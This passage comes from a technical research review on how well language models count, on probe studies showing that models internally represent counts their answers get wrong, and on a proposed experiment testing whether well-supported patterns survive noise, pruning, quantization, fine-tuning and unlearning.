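A rule for counting, such as "add one for each item," has no upper limit. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested whether models behave as if they had such a rule. They gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. The models could not run code or use other tools. Dai and Fan defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gave the exact number more often than not.

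Every model whose limit could be determined stopped counting accurately well before the longest rows, which had 3,000 items. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading model in 2026, reached 317. Accuracy typically fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% as rows grew by about a tenth of the model's capacity. Letting models reason before answering made no difference at the median, although it used over 200 times as many tokens.

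Capacity also depended on the format of what the models were counting. One leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A single general counter should handle both equally well. Still, the ability isn't entirely specific to the format. Across 16 models and 11 formats, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity and the format for 6%. Among six open models with more similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%.

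Some of the errors suggest that models hold a count in separate parts. When counting beyond its limit, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, with the last digit still right. But the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it might have made the error there.

Low support could explain the limits, since few texts count long rows of identical items. Dai and Fan didn't compare the models' capacities with the training data, so this is a guess.

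Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that an Anthropic model also counts the characters it has written since the last line break, which helps it break lines at a consistent width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested seven open models for this ability. The researchers broke 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the position in the line from a model's internal activity.

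The best probe explained 87% of the variation in position in Gemma-2-9B, 79% in Llama-3.1-8B and 36% in GPT-2. Pythia-410m put line breaks in the right place 64% of the time, while the largest GPT-2, with several times as many weights, did so only 20% of the time, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The researchers suspect that the training data matter more, which would fit the support hypothesis as far as learning is concerned.

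These networks represent the character count with many features that each respond to a limited range, rather than with a single feature that goes up by one with each character. For example, one feature in Llama-3.1-8B is strongest around the 62nd character. This resembles subtraction, where individual neurons each favor a range of results.

The ability to track characters in a line doesn't carry over to every other kind of counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always one, two or three, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Counting therefore seems to involve several abilities, and what supports one may not support another.

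### Counts that never reach the answer

A model can give a wrong count even when it represents the right one internally. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times. Two answered correctly, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Linear probes could recover the right number almost perfectly from all three models that answered incorrectly, even at the layers where the wrong answer took over.

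Venkatesh attributes the error to feed-forward blocks about 85–93% of the way through the network, which overwrite the count with a fixed number. When commas separated the words, two of the three models gave the right answer. Disabling the block in Llama-3.2-1B changed some of its wrong answers but corrected none of them, so the block can't be the only cause.

In a list of identical words, the number of words determines how long the prompt is, and a model has to keep track of position anyway, so the probe might have measured length rather than a count. This objection applies less to the letter counts, which Datta and colleagues could also read from early and middle layers before later components suppressed them. They tested their probes on words that had not appeared in the probes' training data.

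Dai and Fan addressed the objection by mixing other items in with the ones to be counted. In six open models, they could read the count and the total length separately. To test whether the models used the count, they changed it. This had no effect on the answer when they changed it at the last position in the prompt, but changing it across all the items, at middle layers, shifted the answer in three of the six models. These three models evidently rely on the count, but not at every place where a probe can find it.

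The count became less exact beyond a model's capacity. In the early layers of five models, the probe's estimate still rose with the true number, but only 30–50% as fast as it did within capacity. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true number rose. These results correct the first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, which examined one model in detail and reported that the readable count disappeared when the model began to fail.

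Models that make similar mistakes may need different repairs. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models to count lists of 3 to 15 different words. When a model was wrong, a probe still recovered the right number 85–96% of the time. Qwen and Gemma models often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward block corrected 20–25% of these errors in two Qwen models but only about 6% in Gemma. Applying the same change more widely in Qwen corrected 84 answers but made 182 wrong.

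The gap between what a model represents and what it answers also appears with video. *RepProbe* (2026) tested models on counting repeated actions in videos and found that a linear probe was more accurate than the model's own answer when both used the same final-layer activity.

This makes the damage to counting in OLMo-2 harder to interpret. The edit altered layers about three quarters of the way through the network, so it may have left the count intact and disrupted only the step that turns it into an answer. A probe on the edited model could test whether the count is still represented.

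## An experiment that could confirm or refute the claim

None of the studies so far varied a pattern's exposure count and diversity separately, allowed for its margin, and then damaged the network in several ways. An experiment that did all this could help decide between the three hypotheses. The design below is this report's own proposal. Its main part trains small models on invented patterns, so that experimenters can set each pattern's support. The rest checks the result in open language models, where the patterns are real but their support has to be estimated.

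### Training on invented rules and tables

The training text consists of web passages, each followed by a short invented problem. A problem has an operator, five symbols and a one-symbol answer. The ten possible symbols appear nowhere else in the text. Some operators follow a rule, for example that the answer is the symbol that comes after the problem's second symbol in a fixed order. Others use a lookup table that gives each string of five symbols an arbitrary answer. A rule counts as one pattern, and so does each table entry, since knowing one entry doesn't help with the others.

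The experiment uses invented symbols because web text already contains an unknown amount of ordinary arithmetic. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), who trained small models on web text and arithmetic in *MathaMAGICal*, instead searched the web text for their problem formats and found none. Their control models, trained without the arithmetic, solved none of the 200 test problems.

Each pattern gets an exposure count of 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 and a diversity of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For a rule, diversity is the number of different problems. For a table entry, the problem is always the same, so diversity is the number of different passages that come before it. Diversity can't exceed the exposure count, which leaves nine of the 12 combinations. In ordinary text, exposure count and diversity tend to rise together, but across these nine combinations their logarithms have a correlation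 of only 0.40, which is low enough to separate their effects.

Every model learns nine rules and 900 table entries, with one rule and 100 entries for each combination. Some rules will be easier than others, and if an easy rule happened to be frequent, its frequency would seem to make it harder to remove. The experimenters therefore rotate the rules over nine runs, so that each rule gets each combination once. Some experiments in *Facts in Stats* similarly changed one thing at a time. Models started from identical weights and learned the same facts from datasets that differed only in diversity.

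Repeating the rotation with five random seeds gives 45 runs. At 60 tokens for each problem and its passage, each run uses about two billion tokens, somewhat less than the three billion Lee and colleagues used for a model with 152 million weights. Computing power shouldn't be an obstacle. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which announced a family of small open models in November 2026, pretraining the smallest, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. That model processed over 400 billion tokens, whereas all 45 runs together need about 90 billion.

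The experimenters test each rule only on problems the model has never seen. A model that had only memorized its training problems would fail this test, which avoids the uncertainty over whether OLMo-2 had memorized its sums. Some models probably won't learn some rules, especially from only 100 different problems, and the experimenters can't measure the robustness of a rule that a model never learned. But dropping these cases would leave only the easy rules at low support, so the analysis should compare each rule with itself at other levels of support.

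The experiment should control when patterns occur, because late exposures strengthen a pattern more than early ones. Each pattern should be spread evenly over training, and the final batch should contain every pattern once. Without that last condition, in a run of 10,000 steps, a pattern with 100 exposures might last occur 100 steps before the end, while one with 100,000 would occur in the final step. The mixture of patterns in the other batches should also stay constant. Gao and colleagues point out that their early and late schedules changed which samples shared a batch, so interference between samples may explain part of the difference they found.

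### The dose that halves an ability

After training, the experimenters damage copies of each model by increasing amounts and find each pattern's half-loss dose, which is the amount of damage that halves the model's above-chance accuracy on that pattern. With ten possible answers, chance is 10%. If accuracy on a pattern starts at 90%, it is 80 points above chance, so the half-loss dose is the amount of damage that lowers it to 50%.

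| Damage | Dose | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Size of the noise relative to the weights | Average over many random draws |
| Pruning | Share of weights set to zero | Choose weights at random or by size |
| Quantization | Gap between neighboring allowed values | Use the same rounding method throughout |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Training steps at a fixed learning rate | Keep all the invented patterns out of the new text |
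| Unlearning | Training steps against one pattern | Use equally many examples for each pattern |

The experiment can't use pruning methods that choose weights based on sample text, because those methods spare whatever is common in that text. If fine-tuning is used to damage the network, the network would relearn any pattern that appeared in the new text.

Measuring the half-loss dose is better than measuring accuracy after a fixed amount of damage, because the ranking of abilities can change with the amount, as it did for mathematics and factual knowledge in one of the earlier experiments. The ranking could still differ at other levels of loss, so the experimenters should also publish the full curves of accuracy against damage.

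The experiment applies the same noise, pruning, quantization and fine-tuning to all the patterns in a model. This avoids a weakness of comparing separately trained models, whose weights may have moved by different amounts. Each answer is a single symbol, which keeps errors from compounding, as single-digit answers did for Shrestha and colleagues.

Unlearning needs a further test, because a model may stop using a pattern without having lost it. Once accuracy on the pattern has fallen to chance, the experimenters train the model on it again and count the examples needed to restore half of the lost accuracy. They also count the examples that a model that has never seen the pattern needs to reach the same accuracy, because otherwise a pattern that is easy to learn would look hard to remove. If the first model needs ten examples and the second needs 200, most of the pattern was probably still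 in the first model's weights.

A possible additional measure is the refined local learning coefficient, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced to study small language models. It estimates how freely the weights can vary near their trained values without raising the loss on a chosen kind of text:

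$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, $\ell$ is the loss on that text, and the average is over nearby weights $w$, with low-loss weights more likely to be chosen. The constants $n$ and $\beta$ set the scale. A low value means many nearby weights work equally well. In Wang and colleagues' models, attention heads that followed simple procedures, such as matching brackets, had lower values than heads that had memorized many common phrases.

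Calculating this value separately for each invented pattern would show whether broad patterns leave the weights more freedom to vary. But it can't replace the half-loss dose. The method assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values. The method also samples weights that keep the loss low, whereas random noise can move the weights in directions that raise it.

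### What the slope means

For each kind of damage, the experimenters then fit the formula

$$\log_{10} D = a_i + b\,\log_{10} n + c\,\log_{10} v$$

where $D$ is the half-loss dose, $n$ the exposure count and $v$ the diversity. The baseline $a_i$ has a separate value for each rule and for each table, so it absorbs differences in how delicate they are. The slopes $b$ and $c$ are also estimated separately for rules and table entries, because diversity means something different for each.

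A slope of 0.3 for exposure count means that ten times as many exposures roughly double the half-loss dose, since $10^{0.3} \approx 2$. The table shows what three slopes would mean for noise, with the dose given as a percentage of the typical size of a weight. All the numbers are invented.

| Exposure count | Dose if $b = 0.30$ | Dose if $b = 0.02$ | Dose if $b = -0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
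| 1,000 | 2.00% | 1.05% | 0.79% |
| 10,000 | 3.98% | 1.10% | 0.63% |
| 100,000 | 7.94% | 1.15% | 0.50% |

With enough runs, a slope of 0.02 could be statistically significant, even though a pattern with 1,000 times the exposure would withstand only 15% more noise. The experimenters should therefore decide how small a slope is too small to matter. Because this is partly a matter of judgment, they must set the limit before anyone sees the results. A reasonable limit is 0.1, at which a pattern with 1,000 times the exposure can withstand only twice as much noise.

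A single slope could also be misleading if the relationship is curved. In the simple model of reinforcement and forgetting, the slope calculated from how long patterns last is 0.34 between frequencies of one step in 10,000 and one in 100, but only 0.01 between one in 100 and one in ten. If real networks behave like this, the average slope will depend on which frequencies the experimenters choose, so they should also report the slope for each tenfold increase in frequency.

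### The margin problem

Frequent patterns will usually start with wider margins, and it isn't obvious whether the analysis should correct for this. Suppose a rare pattern has a margin of two and a pattern with 1,000 times the exposure has a margin of eight. If the noise needed to change an answer is proportional to its margin, the frequent pattern will tolerate four times as much noise. The slope is then 0.20, but it would be zero among patterns with equal margins.

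Both results would be correct, and they need to be reported together. The first would show that exposure makes a pattern harder to remove, and the second that it does so entirely through the margin. The first alone wouldn't distinguish the support hypothesis from the margin hypothesis. With only the second, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that exposure has no effect, because the correction removes the margin differences through which exposure acts.

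Making the margins equal is also hard. An experimenter could select rare patterns with wide margins, but these are unusual and might be robust for another reason, such as being easy to learn. Training on the rare patterns for longer could widen their margins, but then they would no longer be rare.

A better method is to multiply the loss on a rare pattern during training, so that each exposure has a larger effect. The experimenters would adjust the multipliers in trial runs until all the patterns ended with similar margins. Large multipliers might disturb other patterns that share the same weights, so the main runs should also include some without multipliers.

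The experimenters could instead add the margin to the formula as another variable. This takes less compute, but it works only if they measure the margin accurately. A margin measured from a single prompt is noisy, so the correction would be too weak, and part of the margin's effect would be wrongly counted as evidence for the support hypothesis because it would be attributed to exposure count. Averaging the margin over many prompts reduces the error, and comparing the result with that of the reweighted runs would show whether the correction was adequate.

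### Whether robustness scores repeat between runs

All of this assumes that a pattern's half-loss dose depends mostly on the pattern and its support, not on the luck of one training run. An April 2026 study of image classifiers seemed to show that luck matters more. When the random seed changed, the images a classifier forgot most often had almost no relation to those it had forgotten most often before (a rank correlation of about 0.01).

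The finding was a mistake, which the revised version of *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) corrects. Each seed also changed which images were in the training set and their order. Daga and Ramu had matched images across runs by position, so they were usually comparing different images. When they matched the images by file name instead, the correlations in the same runs rose to between 0.35 and 0.53.

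They also repeated the experiment with ten seeds and a fixed training set. They fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and on photographs of birds, and checked after every pass through the data which training images each network classified correctly. The average correlation in image fragility between two runs of the same network was 0.37 to 0.59, depending on the network and the dataset. Between runs of different networks it was lower, at 0.19 to 0.30, so fragility depends partly on the image and partly on the network.

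Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found much closer agreement in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, where they trained networks from scratch on small photographs. The number of times a network forgot each image had an average correlation of 0.89 between seeds. The two studies differ in data, networks and scoring, so it isn't clear why the newer figure is lower. Both also measure forgetting during training, when the network keeps seeing the same images, rather than whether what it learned survives damage. In Daga and Ramu's experiment, networks relearned a forgotten image by the next pass about half the time or more.

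Moderate agreement is enough if the experimenters average over several runs. If single runs have a correlation of $r$, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between averages of $k$ runs:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

For Toneva and colleagues' figure of 0.892, the formula gives 0.976 with five runs, the same value they found when they compared two groups of five seeds. With a starting correlation of 0.45, as in some of Daga and Ramu's experiments, five runs would give 0.80 and ten would give 0.89. Five seeds are therefore probably enough to compare groups of patterns, but conclusions about individual table entries would need more seeds.

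An experiment that moves patterns between frequencies from run to run could easily repeat the mistake in the April version. Every rule and table entry should have a permanent label, and the analysis should match results by that label. Daga and Ramu suggest comparing a run with itself to check that the correlation is exactly 1. It would also help to shuffle the labels and confirm that the apparent effect of exposure disappears.

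Their results on class size show why the experimenters should set exposure directly. Classes with fewer images were no more likely to be forgotten, but this is weak evidence against the support hypothesis because neither dataset could have revealed much about exposure. The training procedure showed retinal scans from small classes more often to make up for their rarity, and the bird classes were all of similar size.

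### Counting facts in open models

Small models trained on invented symbols may not behave like practical language models. The second part of the experiment therefore repeats the damage on models whose developers have published the training data and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The Olmicro family has five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a larger family whose training data are also public. K2 Horizon, a group of six models with up to 375 billion weights, is another possibility. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026) reports that the K2 Horizon release includes the training data and checkpoints.

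Using more than one family matters because the result could depend on the network's design. In Olmicro, for example, 80% of the layers are recurrent and process text through a running memory, while standard transformers use attention in every layer.

To count how often a fact occurs, the experimenters need an index of the training text. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one based on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a computer can count them from the positions of the first and last. The index takes up seven bytes per token, and counting a phrase in over a trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

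These counts are approximate. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the index to count medical terms, notes that a word can have several encodings, depending on capital letters and on whether a space comes before it. A count for "Paris" has to add these up. The index can also find two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. A passage that mentions both France and Paris may not state that Paris is the capital of France. The co-occurrence counts in the earlier unlearning study of OLMo have the same weakness. The experimenters should read a random sample of matches for each kind of fact and estimate what share state the fact.

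The experimenters should compare facts of one type, such as capitals, so that they don't mistake differences in wording or difficulty for effects of frequency. The facts should also have answers of similar length and few conflicting answers in the training text. The experimenters shouldn't treat facts as equally difficult because the model is equally confident about them, since confidence rises with exposure. They should match facts by confidence only in the analysis with equal margins.

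Timing also matters, because developers often change the data late in training. Olmicro's pretraining is followed by 100 billion tokens of specially selected text and then another 100 billion for training on long inputs. If a fact is common in the selected text, a larger share of its appearances come near the end. The experimenters should therefore count each fact's appearances separately for each stage and compare facts that are spread similarly across the stages.

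### Estimating the support of a rule

A corpus index can count how often the word "Paris" appears, but not how often addition would help to predict the text. Addition can help to predict a receipt, a football score or the age of someone born in 1950, and these have no phrase in common that the index could count. The string "2 + 2 = 4" might occur thousands of times in jokes and slogans without helping a model learn to add.

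One approach is to estimate each document's influence on the model's answers, as Ruis and colleagues did for the Cohere models. In principle, the total influence of all documents on the answers to many different addition problems would measure how much of the data supports addition. To show that their estimates contain real information, they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and trained again, which lowered accuracy more than removing random documents did. But scoring every document in the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample.

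More seriously, influence estimates become less reliable as support rises. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts and rules, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. They then checked what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. TRAK found about 90% when each fact was stated in a single document, but less than 10% when each was stated in 50. EK-FAC, the method Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. For rules, no method of this kind found more than 32%.

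An error that grows with support is especially harmful here because it could make a broad pattern look narrow. Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods score tokens. The usual gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token, so a token predicted with 99% confidence counts for very little even if it states the fact. They changed the loss used for scoring and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of the right documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't measure total support. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one may change almost nothing, although removing all 50 would erase it.

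Influence estimates could also bias the result. They give more weight to directions of low curvature, and curvature also affects how much harm noise does. If estimated support correlated with robustness to noise, that might be partly because both depend on curvature.

Influence scores are more reliable when totaled over large groups of documents than for single documents. Lee and colleagues calculated influence by working backward through the training steps. Over 100 steps, their estimates closely predicted what happened when they removed data and retrained (typical rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in four 100-step periods). Over the full training of a smaller model, the correlation was only about 0.2. The ranking of individual blocks of text hardly carried over from one run to another, but the differences between kinds of text did. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*,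 similarly found scores for single documents too noisy in Olmo 3's seven-billion-weight model, and added them up over 576 combinations of topic and format. Unlearning the topics with high scores harmed the matching ability more than unlearning random selections did.

The most direct way to measure a rule's support is to remove the data that might teach it and train again. Lee and colleagues did this on a small scale, starting with a model that could solve 17 of the 200 test problems. They removed an eighth of the training blocks at a time and continued training with three seeds each time.

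| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums and products | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

The result for worked examples is less decisive than it looks, because those examples had the same format as the test. Removing them may have hurt the model's grasp of the format as much as its arithmetic. A better test would use a format that appears in none of the removed data. When the researchers removed web text, the model solved 15 more problems than when they removed data at random. This may be because the share of arithmetic in the remaining data rose from 50% to 57%, not because web text was harmful. The experimenters should replace whatever they remove with an equal amount of unrelated text.

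Removing all the arithmetic from web text is much harder than removing labeled blocks. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a version of a public web collection with the mathematics filtered out. The simplest filters would have left only a small fraction of the text. The filter the researchers used removed texts with symbols such as "+" and "=" but kept dates and times in common formats, so some information about the order of numbers must have remained. For this experiment, it would be enough to remove several different amounts of arithmetic and measure how quickly arithmetic ability declines.

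Retraining can also put rules and facts on the same scale. The experimenters would run the original and retrained models on a fresh sample of ordinary text and add up the difference in loss:

$$\text{support} = \sum_t \left(\ell_t^{\text{without}} - \ell_t^{\text{with}}\right)$$

Suppose that training without the arithmetic data raises the loss by two bits on one token in 10,000. Over 400 billion tokens of training text, the arithmetic rule would save about 80 million bits. A fact that saves eight bits at each of 1,000 occurrences saves only 8,000 bits. These totals are the bits saved per occurrence multiplied by the number of occurrences, which is also how the quantization model defines the total gain from a skill.

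A change that small is easy to mistake for a chance difference between training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing single examples by training 2,550 small models. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. Models with the same seed started from the same weights and went through the data in the same order, so chance differences largely canceled. Removing whole kinds of data should have larger effects and need fewer runs. Testing six rules with five seeds would take 35 runs, or about 35 days on one machine at the size of the smallest Olmicro model.

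### Which results would decide the question

The experimenters should publish their predictions before training anything. The table gives the main ones, where the slope is the effect of exposure count on the half-loss dose. A slope counts as positive if its whole margin of error is above 0.1, negative if the whole margin is below −0.1, and negligible if the whole margin is between those values. Otherwise, the experiment needs more runs.

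| Slope overall | Slope at equal margins | Hypothesis favored |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Support |
| Positive | Negligible | Margin |
| Negligible | Negligible, with large differences between rules | Implementation |
| Negative | Any | None of the claim survives for that kind of damage |

If diversity has a positive slope at equal margins and exposure count doesn't, then varied examples make a pattern harder to remove, but repeated ones don't. This result would most strongly support the idea that counting and arithmetic are harder to remove than isolated facts. If only exposure count has a positive slope, a sentence copied 100,000 times should be as hard to remove as a rule with 100,000 different examples.

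A positive slope at equal margins could still have more than one cause. To tell which is responsible, the experimenters can disable parts of the network one at a time and count how many it can lose before a rule fails. If frequent or varied rules have more backups, redundancy is probably how support protects them, and the support hypothesis stands. If the number of backups varies between rules but is unrelated to support, and it predicts the half-loss dose, that favors the implementation hypothesis. Correcting for redundancy before checking whether it depends on support would repeat the mistake of reporting only the results at equal margins.

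Five kinds of damage, two slopes and two analyses give 20 results, even before rules are separated from table entries. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance. Daga and Ramu had this problem when they compared ways of choosing training images. The smallest of their 48 p-values was 0.007, which would look convincing by itself, but none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The main test should therefore cover only the exposure slope at equal margins, for noise and for unrelated fine-tuning, with the other results treated as secondary.

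The slopes may also have different signs for different kinds of damage. For example, frequent patterns might tolerate more noise but take fewer unlearning steps to remove, since a confident answer produces large updates when the model is trained against it. The general claim would then be false, because no single ranking of patterns from shallow to deep would hold for every kind of damage. A narrower claim about noise could still be true, but it wouldn't help a developer predict which knowledge would survive unlearning.

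The two parts of the experiment could also give different results. If exposure protects invented patterns but not real facts of the same type, large models may have enough capacity or training to make the effect negligible. Training the invented patterns into models of several sizes would test this. If exposure protects real facts but not invented patterns, the more likely cause is some other property of frequent facts, such as their links to other things the model has learned. The experimenters could then add such links to the invented tables, keep the exposure counts the same, and measure the half-loss doses again.
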